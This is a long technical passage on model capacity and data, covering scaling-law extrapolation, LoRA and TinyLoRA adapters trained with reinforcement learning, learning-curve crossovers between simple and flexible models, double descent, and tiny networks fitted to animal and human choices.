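The scaling laws from the last section give a rough estimate of how much the smallest Qwen3 model could still improve with more data. With Hoffmann's rounded constants, its loss after 36 trillion tokens would be about 0.07 above its limit, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.012. With the refitted constants, the figures are 0.02 and 0.005. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants, and those runs used different text and methods from Qwen's. Still, the estimates suggest how a model can keep improving in principle while the gains become too small for most tests to detect.

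### Ceilings depend on the task

A model can be close to its limit on one test and far from it on another. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed scores from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores for each model size and date, so their figures describe the best few models rather than typical ones.

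| Test | Best 13-billion-parameter models, earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge | 15% | 52% |

Mathematics scores rose from 3 to 94 percent at a fixed parameter count, so the low early scores did not reflect a limit on what 13 billion parameters could do. Knowledge improved much less. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the best fine-tuned ones on MMLU-Pro, but far behind them on MATH. The storage measurements would lead us to expect this, since later training can teach a model to use what it knows but can't fit many more unrelated facts into the same parameters.

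Size still matters in mathematics, though. In the fitted formula, the recent effect of size is larger for MATH than for MMLU-Pro when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the formula uses natural logarithms, cutting the model from 13 billion parameters to 1.3 billion would lower the MATH score from 94 to about 73 percent and the MMLU-Pro score from 52 to about 27 percent. Increasing the model to 130 billion parameters would add about 5 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU-Pro. Larger models gain little on MATH mainly because the score is already near 100 percent.

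The figure of 94 percent calls for some caution. In a separate analysis by training compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable MATH score is 54 percent for 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. Recent gains on MATH came mostly from models trained with more compute than average, so the best small models probably score well partly because of very long training. Some may also have trained on problems much like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this for a newer contest, AIME 2025, but they used scores on a sample of MATH problems as the baseline, so their check couldn't detect inflated MATH scores.

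### Raising a small model's score without adding parameters

Better data is the simplest way to improve a small model. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained models with just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of web text. Keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational raised MMLU scores from 33 to 37 percent and scores on the ARC science questions from 46 to 57 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest one reason, since junk text in the training data sharply reduced how many useful facts a model stored.

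Ordinary training shows a small model only the token that came next, while distillation trains it to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Google's report on Gemma 2 (2024) compared the two methods on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The average score on three tests was 60.3 with ordinary training and 67.7 with distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Both versions were the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, so the one with ordinary training had not reached the limit set by its parameter count.

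A small model also uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts at a problem with the same compute. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05, 27 attempts give a 75 percent chance. Repeated attempts help less when problems differ in difficulty. If p is 0.1 on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.05, but 27 attempts at each solve only about 47 percent of all the problems, because more attempts don't help where p is zero.

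Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out which model to train when the budgets for training and answering are both fixed, in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They tested models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter could make 27 attempts at each passage, and at least one was right for 49.9 percent of passages. A 455-million-parameter model trained on the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter could make only about two attempts within the same answering budget, and reached 27.3 percent. Small overtrained models did better on all eight tasks.

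The smaller, overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks that Roberts and colleagues tried, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower, as Springer and colleagues' results would suggest. With one fine-tuning method, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8 percent on SciQ, while a 347-million-parameter model scored 57.6 percent.

These results are consistent with the argument that a larger model performs better with enough data, because the larger models here had much less data and fewer attempts. The scoring also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would need some way to recognise the right answer. That is easy for a program with good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but hard for an obscure date.

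Looking up facts works better than guessing them repeatedly. In 2022, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it is continuing. It predicted a varied collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. RETRO's network could be small because the database contained much of the information that GPT-3 has to store in its weights, but the whole system was still large because it included the database.

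## Does training only a few parameters of a large model impose the same limit?

Developers who adapt a large language model to a new task often freeze its weights and train an adapter, a small set of added numbers. The adapted model still has billions of parameters, but training can change only a few million of them, or 13 in one extreme case. The four premises from the first section still apply, but the relevant class is now every function the frozen weights and the adapter can produce together. In this section, capacity means the number of bits the trained parameters can store.

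### Low-rank adapters

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + BA,

where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. (In practice, a fixed constant also multiplies BA.) If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. W contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many.

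The product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapter can change every weight, but it can't change them independently. With r = 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same list of 4,096 numbers, and with r = 16, every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 lists. A rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 3 million parameters, and a rank-256 adapter has about 700 million.

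Adapters test the argument more cleanly than models of different sizes do, because their classes are nested. A rank-16 adapter can make any change that a rank-1 adapter can, and full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, can make any change that either can. Approximation error therefore can't rise as rank increases, so with enough data and good training, full fine-tuning should do at least as well as any adapter.

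### Slower learning instead of a floor

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on billions of tokens of raw code and mathematical web pages, and on much smaller sets of questions with answers. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

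| Training data | Test | Best score, rank-256 adapter | Best score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

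On raw code, the gap between full fine-tuning and the adapters grew with the data. After 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning had done after 4 billion. The final gap was only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems, but higher ranks consistently did better after the first billion tokens. On the smaller datasets, high-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning, but a rank-16 adapter reached only 35.8 percent on HumanEval after four passes through the coding questions.

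Training with adapters also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model with rank-256 adapters averaged 61.7 percent on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 54.5 percent for the fully fine-tuned model.

A year later, *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced how the gap develops. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. Each model went through the data once, so every step used new examples. The researchers measured loss instead of test scores.

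High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first, then fell behind, and those with the lowest rank fell behind soonest. After that they kept learning, but less efficiently, and their loss didn't stop at a distinct floor.

An adapter's loss must have a floor in principle, because the adapter has a finite number of settings and one of them has the lowest loss. But an adapter can keep improving long after it has fallen behind a larger one, perhaps by replacing less useful patterns with more useful ones, rather than learning normally until it is full and then stopping. Comparing an adapter with a larger one is therefore a better way to tell whether it is too small than waiting for its loss to flatten.

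An adapter's performance doesn't depend only on how many parameters are trained. Thinking Machines found that an adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward layers. Training on large batches of examples also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. The researchers suspect that the product BA is harder to optimise than W itself, which would make the extra loss from large batches an optimisation error.

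### How much can a reward teach?

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict every token of a worked answer. Its total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise that dataset. Thinking Machines put this loss at around 1 bit per token for typical datasets, so memorising 100 million tokens takes at most about 100 million bits. Learning only the general patterns should take fewer bits.

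This count doesn't fully explain Biderman and colleagues' results. A rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter measured earlier, it could hold about 80 million bits, roughly the information in 73 million tokens of coding questions and answers. But the adapter was already behind after one pass, so limited capacity probably wasn't the only reason.

Reinforcement learning supplies much less information. The model writes its own solutions to a problem, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A solution may be thousands of tokens long, but because the model produced it, only the mark adds information about which answers are right. Each mark carries at most 1 bit, and less when the result is predictable. If the model already succeeds 90 percent of the time, a mark carries 0.47 bits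 on average, and if the model never succeeds, it carries none.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt's mark supplies at most one bit, so the marks could supply at most 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, nearly ten for each bit. Its peak accuracy matched that of full fine-tuning, within the noise in the results. Adapters of different ranks also learned at almost the same pace when the team trained a Qwen3 model on a larger and harder set of problems.

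The calculation shows that a rank-1 adapter can store all the information in the marks. Experiments were still needed to test whether such an adapter can make the right change to the model. The limit of 1 bit per attempt may apply only to this family of reinforcement learning methods, known as policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict how its environment responds could extract more information from each attempt.

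### Thirteen trained parameters

LoRA can't shrink much below 3 million parameters on a model of this size, because even a rank-1 adapter needs two lists of numbers for every weight matrix. For the 13-parameter experiment described in the first section, Morris and colleagues developed a smaller kind of adapter, TinyLoRA:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix W and describe the two directions in which it acts most strongly. P₁, P₂ and so on are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and each sets how far W moves along one random combination of those directions. Many weight matrices share the same trained numbers, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

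The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the test was GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The explanation for the rank-1 adapter doesn't work for this one, whose thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. At one bit each, the marks on those attempts could supply over 400 times as much information as the adapter could hold. If 13 numbers are enough, most of the marks must push training towards the same few changes.

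Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse because the model has to learn to reproduce everything in a worked solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, features that go with success are repeatedly reinforced, while the rest tend to cancel out. This is plausible, but the models trained by the two methods also learned from different text. The supervised models copied solutions they hadn't written, and the researchers note that training on a model's own solutions might give different results.

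Training an adapter with 16 parameters raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 80.9 percent, and training one with 252 raised it to 85.4, compared with 87.0 when all 3 billion parameters were trained. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed smaller adapters to come within 5 percent of their fully fine-tuned performance, which would be hard to explain if the adapter itself supplied the ability.

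### How large was the gain?

It isn't clear that training the 13 parameters improved the model by 15 points. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2 percent, not 76. But all the scores in that row match those *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model before instruction tuning. The row therefore seems to describe the base model rather than the instruction-tuned model named above it, so we can't use it to determine the instruction-tuned model's score before training.

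Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, found that the instruction-tuned model scored 90.9 percent before any adapter training. Adapters with up to 16 parameters, trained with reinforcement learning, added at most 0.4 points. The study wasn't an exact replication of Morris and colleagues' work, because it shared the trained parameters among weight matrices differently and used harder training problems. But neither difference affects the untrained score, which nearly matches the 91 percent that Morris and colleagues reported after training.

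Differences in prompts or grading could explain the lower starting point. Morris and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, while Kulkarni and colleagues used a checker that accepts equivalent expressions. If the untrained model often gave right answers in the wrong form, a tiny adapter could gain many points by correcting the form, but neither paper tests this.

The base model did improve, but the size of the gain depended on how its tokens were selected. A language model can sample each token according to its probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with 64 trained parameters raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B by 15.8 points from 64.9 percent with sampling, but by only 1 point from 88.0 percent with greedy decoding. The untrained model's most probable tokens therefore already led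 to the right answer on most problems, and training mainly made the model more likely to sample them.

In another case, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often got stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding and scored only 41.5 percent. Training an adapter with only two parameters raised the score by 27.3 points, partly by stopping the repetition.

### Was the adapter too small, or the training too weak?

Good settings for so few parameters can be found without gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues tried one setting at a time, scored it on 256 problems, and used a statistical model of all the scores so far to choose the next. With four parameters on the base Qwen2.5-7B, this search raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 10.3 points with sampling, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had therefore missed better settings, so some of the remaining error was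 optimisation error even with four parameters. With 64 or 256 parameters, the search generally did worse than reinforcement learning.

On three models outside the Qwen family (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B), reinforcement learning with up to four trained parameters changed accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points, and the gradient-free search did about as well. A rank-32 LoRA adapter, with tens of millions of parameters, raised greedy GSM8K accuracy by about 19 points on both Llama and Mistral. Since two very different methods failed to find good values for so few parameters, there probably weren't any to find. This is the limit described in the first two premises, and it appeared in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in total.

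### What the frozen weights contribute

The 13-parameter adapter only selects one of at most 2^208 versions of a model that already understands English and can do arithmetic, so its result doesn't refute the argument about capacity. If the task were to learn unrelated facts, 208 bits would be enough to store the facts about at most about four of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

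Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and learns only a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They also warn that Qwen, which needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance, may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's developers had trained it on data chosen to improve its maths. Using Llama makes the rank-1 result better evidence that a small adapter can be enough.

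Reinforcement learning can also do more than make a model favor answers it already gave often. Zeng and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B and counted how many competition problems it solved at least once in k attempts. The trained model was 13 to 30 points ahead of the original for k up to 128. If training had only made the model choose more reliably among its usual answers, the gap should have nearly closed by k = 128. This experiment changed every weight, so it doesn't show whether a tiny adapter could do the same.

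The idea that a few directions may be enough is older than these adapters. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed training a network along only a limited number of random directions. They defined a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of directions that reaches a chosen share of full performance. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to fine-tuning language models in 2020. In fine-tuning, the intrinsic dimension depends on the starting model as well as the task, since a model that can already nearly do the task needs less change. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't mean that a small model could learn the task from scratch.

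Biderman and colleagues note that these earlier studies used tasks that are easy for modern models. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code and maths, the change in the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. This difference alone doesn't prove that a low rank is insufficient, because full fine-tuning may use more directions than it needs. The growing gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on billions of tokens of raw code is stronger evidence.

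### Fewer trained bits, less estimation error

A small adapter can also have an advantage, because training has fewer ways to fit the accidents of a small dataset. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new problems. Let C be the size of the compressed adapter in bits and m the number of training problems. If the researchers measure success with many attempts at each training problem, then with probability 1 − δ the success rate on new problems is at least about

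success rate on training problems − √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

The number of frozen parameters doesn't appear in the formula. For a 208-bit adapter, 7,500 training problems and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.10. A model that solved 91 percent of its training problems would be guaranteed to solve at least about 81 percent of new ones. For an uncompressed rank-1 adapter of 48 million bits, the penalty is about 47, so the lower bound on the success rate is far below zero and guarantees nothing.

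The guarantee holds only if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems. The frozen model must also be fixed before the training problems are drawn, so the guarantee fails if the model saw them during pretraining.

To get accurate models with so few trained bits, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to match its token probabilities and rounded the result. The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the larger ones' accuracy across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the base model's and within 6 to 11 percent of the fine-tuned models'. On maths, training a small adapter this way gave rewards about 10 percent higher than applying reinforcement learning to it directly for the same number of steps. As in the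 gradient-free search, the small adapter had better possible settings than the ones direct reinforcement learning found.

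## When does a simpler model win, and when does the order reverse?

If the argument in the first section is right, any advantage a small adapter or other simple model has on a small dataset should disappear as the dataset grows. The direct test is to train a simple model and a more flexible one on increasingly large samples from the same source and see whether their learning curves cross. In this section, a model's capacity means the range of functions it can represent.

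### Two linear classifiers

Suppose a spam filter checks which of n words appear in an email. Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, and assumes that words occur independently within each group. It turns the counts into one weight per word, adds up the weights and a constant, and labels the email as spam if the total is positive. Logistic regression also adds up one weight per word and a constant, but chooses all the weights together to separate the two groups as well as possible.

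In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) proved that logistic regression's error is no higher than naive Bayes's when data is unlimited. Their proof uses a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training mistakes. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to n, the number of input features, to get close to the error it would reach with unlimited data. Naive Bayes can get close to its own, usually higher, limit with a number proportional to log n.

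The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, by counting. The chance that an estimate is off by more than a given margin falls exponentially with the number of examples, so getting all 2n estimates right takes only a little more data than getting one right. With 10 words, a standard bound shows that about 330 emails of each kind are enough for a 95 percent chance that every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. With 1,000 words, about 560 are enough.

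Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate predictions, because small errors in the n terms can add up in the total. Ng and Jordan therefore need a further condition. It holds, for example, if a fixed share of the words carry information about the class and the words really are independent within each class. The totals then tend to lie far from zero, so small errors rarely change their sign.

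Parameter count can't explain why naive Bayes does better with little data and logistic regression with a lot. Naive Bayes estimates 2n + 1 probabilities and logistic regression n + 1 weights, so naive Bayes learns faster despite having more parameters. With yes/no inputs, naive Bayes can represent any linear rule, so the two methods have the same function class and the same approximation error. Naive Bayes can still settle at a higher error as data grows because it doesn't search that class for the rule with the fewest mistakes, so the argument's third premise fails. Its independence assumption speeds up learning but causes this higher error when the assumption is false.

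Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, and Viering and Loog count seven in which the learning curves crossed. In a few others, logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes. Most of those few were particularly small, so the data may have run out before the curves could cross.

### Logistic regression against decision trees

Comparing models with different capacities is closer to the original argument. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the inputs and predicts from the training examples that had the same results. With more data it can use more tests, so its capacity grows with the dataset, while logistic regression keeps a fixed number of weights.

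In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) drew learning curves for both methods on 36 datasets. The largest training set for each dataset ranged from 320 to 1.2 million examples.

| As the training set grew | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees overtook logistic regression | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtook trees | 4 |
| Trees led throughout | 9 |
| Logistic regression led throughout | 5 |
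| No clear winner at the largest size | 6 |
| The result depended on the measure | 1 |

Viering and Loog also count 15 crossings, but they describe the trees as better on large samples, which leaves out the four cases where logistic regression overtook the trees. In three of those four, even the best model separated the classes poorly, and in two of them logistic regression had 78 parameters to estimate. Its estimates probably needed a fair amount of data to stabilize, while the trees kept fitting noise.

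In almost every dataset, the logistic regression curve had levelled off by the largest size or was clearly about to, as the first premise predicts. The trees' curves had rarely levelled off.

The amount of noise predicted the winner well. Perlich and colleagues measured how separable the two classes were by the chance that the best model gave a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other. Where this chance was at least 85 percent, trees were more accurate at the largest size on all but two datasets, leaving out three that every method solved almost perfectly. Of the 13 datasets where it was at most 80 percent, ten had a distinguishable winner on at least one measure, and logistic regression ranked examples better on eight of those ten. The test is slightly circular, because a dataset counts as separable if trees do very well on it. But the pattern agrees with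 the formula from the first section, in which more noise moves the crossover point to a larger dataset.

Trees can need a lot of data to overtake logistic regression. On a patent dataset, the noisiest of those where they eventually did, they needed more than 100,000 examples. The crossover point also depends on the performance measure. On census data, trees became more accurate than logistic regression with around 10,000 examples but were still worse at ranking people with 40,000.

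A comparison at a single training size can therefore favour either method, depending on the size chosen. Perlich and colleagues could have reported 22 wins for trees on accuracy, 13 draws and one loss by choosing the size on each dataset that favoured trees, or 8 wins, 14 draws and 14 losses by choosing sizes that favoured logistic regression. An earlier study by Lim, Loh and Shih found that logistic regression made 7 percent fewer errors than trees, but its training sets averaged only 900 examples.

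Comparisons across many datasets suggest the same pattern. In 2018, Strang and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models on 294 datasets. OpenML's guide to reproducing the analysis, *Strang et al. (2018)*, lists the pairs as linear and nonlinear versions of support vector machines, neural networks and decision trees. Viering and Loog report that the nonlinear models tended to do better on large datasets, and that the number of inputs also mattered. This is weaker evidence than a learning curve, because large datasets may differ from small ones in other ways. *PMLBmini* (2024) tested models on 44 datasets with at most 500 examples each, and found that neural networks and automated model searches often did not appreciably beat logistic regression.

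### Large networks on small datasets

Large neural networks can match smaller ones even when data is scarce, so these results don't mean that a small dataset always calls for a small model. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained image classifiers on datasets ranging from a few images per class to more than a million images in total. With about 2.3 images per class, a network with 16 times the usual number of parameters did no worse than the standard version. The network width needed to get close to the best result was about the same with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million.

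The larger networks became overconfident on small samples, which raised their loss but hardly affected their accuracy. Bornschein and colleagues corrected this by using a held-out tenth of the data to fit one number that scales down the network's confidence.

They also compared different network designs and found no pair whose learning curves crossed by more than the uncertainty in the results. They therefore conjecture that if one large network beats another at some dataset size, it does so at every size. The conjecture covers only networks so large that doubling them brings no noticeable gain. It explicitly excludes logistic regression, whose limited capacity keeps it from approaching the irreducible loss however much data it gets. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the crossings between logistic regression and trees.

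In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained networks with 11, 43 and 140 million parameters on as few as 10 images per class, without regularisation. The smallest network didn't have the highest accuracy on any of their many-class datasets. The 43-million-parameter network was more accurate than the largest one on birds, flowers and cars.

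Language models trained for many passes over the same text overfit, at least with the usual settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. The largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even though they tuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each size.

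The order changed when they also tuned weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. Loss then fell with every increase in size, roughly as

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The small model's earlier advantage therefore came from weak regularisation of the larger one. The same may be true of the overfitting term in Bryant and Liu's scaling law.

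Size alone brought limited gains, though. By this formula, going from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.05, and no further increase could lower it by more than another 0.04. Training several smaller models and averaging their outputs worked better. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model improved by adding parameters alone. Kim and colleagues then distilled eight such models into one with 300 million parameters, which also beat that limit. A small model can therefore outperform much larger ones trained on the same data if its training uses the data better. Extra parameters still helped, since the best results came from averaging several larger models.

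### When more data makes a model worse

Double descent can happen as a model grows or as data grows while the model stays fixed. In the second case, extra examples temporarily make predictions worse. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, call this peaking and trace its discovery to 1989.

A linear model with 100 weights can fit 20 examples exactly in many ways, and the usual method picks the solution with the smallest weights. With 100 examples, only one setting of the weights fits exactly, and it often needs very large weights to reproduce the noise in every outcome. With 1,000 examples, no setting can reproduce all the noise, so most of it averages out.

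The size of the peak is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the 100 inputs be independent and normally distributed, with equal effects on the outcome, and let the predictable part of the outcome and the noise each have a variance of 1. With n examples, the expected excess error is

(1 − n/100) + n/(99 − n) for n below 99, and 100/(n − 101) for n above 101.

In the first formula, 1 − n/100 is the part of the signal that the model hasn't learned, and n/(99 − n) is the effect of fitting noise. The second formula is the first section's rule, parameters times noise variance divided by n, corrected for random inputs. The table compares this model with a smaller one that uses only 10 of the inputs and can't get its excess error below 0.9. Always predicting the average outcome would give an excess error of 1.

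| Training examples | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 100 inputs, tuned ridge penalty (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.01 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 1.14 | 10.10 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 1.09 | 11.11 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Without a penalty, the curves cross twice. The larger model leads at 20 examples, when neither model is useful yet, falls far behind at around 100, and stays ahead from just after 200. Testing both models only at 90 examples would therefore give a badly misleading picture of the larger one. With a ridge penalty on large weights, tuned for each sample size, the peak in error disappears and the larger model leads throughout. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion for a broader range of regression problems.

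In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for many standard methods, using default settings, on 72 carefully chosen tabular datasets. In about 14 percent of the curves, error rose somewhere as data grew or returns failed to diminish steadily. Peaks appeared in 4.4 percent, no more than the worst-case false positive rate of their statistical test. But peaks were common for a few methods, including linear discriminant analysis, whose error peaked when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of inputs, as theory predicts. Yan and colleagues did not test whether tuning would remove these peaks.

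In another 7.1 percent of curves, the error rose and didn't recover within the available data. Loog and Viering call this dipping. It can persist even with unlimited data, but only if the model's class doesn't contain the best predictor and training minimises something other than the error the researchers measure. A simple model's error can therefore rise with more data instead of levelling off.

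### What moves the crossover point

Noise delays the point at which a more complex model overtakes a simpler one, and good regularisation can bring that point forward or remove it. The model's assumptions also matter, as naive Bayes shows. They reduce how much the model has to learn from data if they are correct, but add error that more data can't remove if they are false.

Linse and Martinetz's best network reached 24 percent accuracy on photographs of 196 kinds of car, with about 42 training images per kind. An older classifier that used features designed by people had reached 69.5 percent. But similar classifiers did worse than the networks on aircraft (49 percent against 69) and on birds (5 percent against 30), so the knowledge built into the features has to suit the task.

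A large pretrained model may outperform a small one from the first few examples because it has already learned from other data. Models pretrained on many other tables can have the same advantage on tabular data. Small models have a better chance when the data is noisy, examples are few, and someone already knows roughly what form the answer takes. Records of people's choices often meet these conditions.

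### Estimating the crossover from a subsample

Anyone with a dataset can draw both learning curves by setting aside a test set and training both models on random subsets of the remaining data. The subset sizes should grow by a constant factor, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Each size needs several subsets, and both models should train on the same ones. Perlich and colleagues used ten subsets per size and treated two models as different only if each one's average lay outside the other's error bars.

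Viering and Loog recommend retuning settings such as the ridge penalty at every training set size, because the best values can change a great deal with the amount of data. A penalty tuned at only one size could easily create or hide a crossing.

If the curves haven't crossed yet, fitting a formula to each may show where they will. Viering and Loog find that a power law with a floor, error = c + a × n^(−b), often fits well. For the straight line and the quadratic from the first section, b is 1. The line's expected loss is 4.489 with 20 examples and 4.289 with 40, lower than the quadratic's 4.600 and 4.300. Solving for a and c gives floors of 4.089 for the line and 4.000 for the quadratic, and correctly places the crossover at 45 examples.

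The crossover estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the quadratic's loss at 40 examples came out as 4.34 instead of 4.30, an error of 1 percent, the same calculation would put the crossover at 270. Yan and colleagues note that extrapolated curves often do no better at choosing a model than taking whichever one leads at the largest size tested. An extrapolation is therefore more useful for judging whether extra data could change the choice than for predicting exactly when. Fitting the curves without the largest subsets, then predicting the loss at those sizes, gives some idea of how far to trust the extrapolation.

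The same problem affects a popular shortcut called successive halving, which tries many models on a small subset, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. In Yan and colleagues' tests, it almost always found the best or second-best model when learning curves rarely crossed, but less often when they crossed frequently.

When the crossover is close to the amount of data available, combining the models may work better than choosing between them. On California housing data, Perlich and colleagues gave a decision tree the logistic regression's prediction as an extra input. The combination did about as well as the better of the two models on small and large training sets, and substantially better than either near the crossover.

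## Why can a network of one to four units match larger ones at predicting choices?

Psychologists usually predict the choices of people and animals with formulas that have two to ten parameters. A wrong prediction may come from randomness, which no model can remove, or from a pattern that the formula can't represent. A more flexible model can help distinguish the two. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted neural networks of various sizes to choices recorded in six simple games. The networks predicted choices better than the formulas did, and on animal data a network with one to four units did as well as larger ones. Here, a model's capacity is the range of ways it can turn past choices and rewards into a prediction of the next choice.

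### The games

In reversal learning, the simplest task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, until the odds swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each option leads to its usual state on 80 percent of trials and to a different state on the rest, and the state sets the chance of a reward. If a reward follows a rare transition, an animal that understands the task should credit the state rather than the option it chose. A third task also occasionally swaps which option usually leads to which state.

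People played harder versions: reversal learning with three options, a game with four options whose payoffs drift over time, and a two-stage task with another choice at the second stage.

### Parameters and state variables

A common classical model keeps a value, Q, for each option. After each choice, it updates the value of the chosen option:

new Q = Q + α × (reward − Q).

With α = 0.3, a reward of 1 raises Q from 0.5 to 0.65. The learning rate α is a parameter, fixed once fitted, while Q is a state variable that changes from trial to trial and stores information from earlier trials. With two options, this model has two state variables, one Q for each option, and two parameters, α and a number that sets how strongly the Q values affect the choice.

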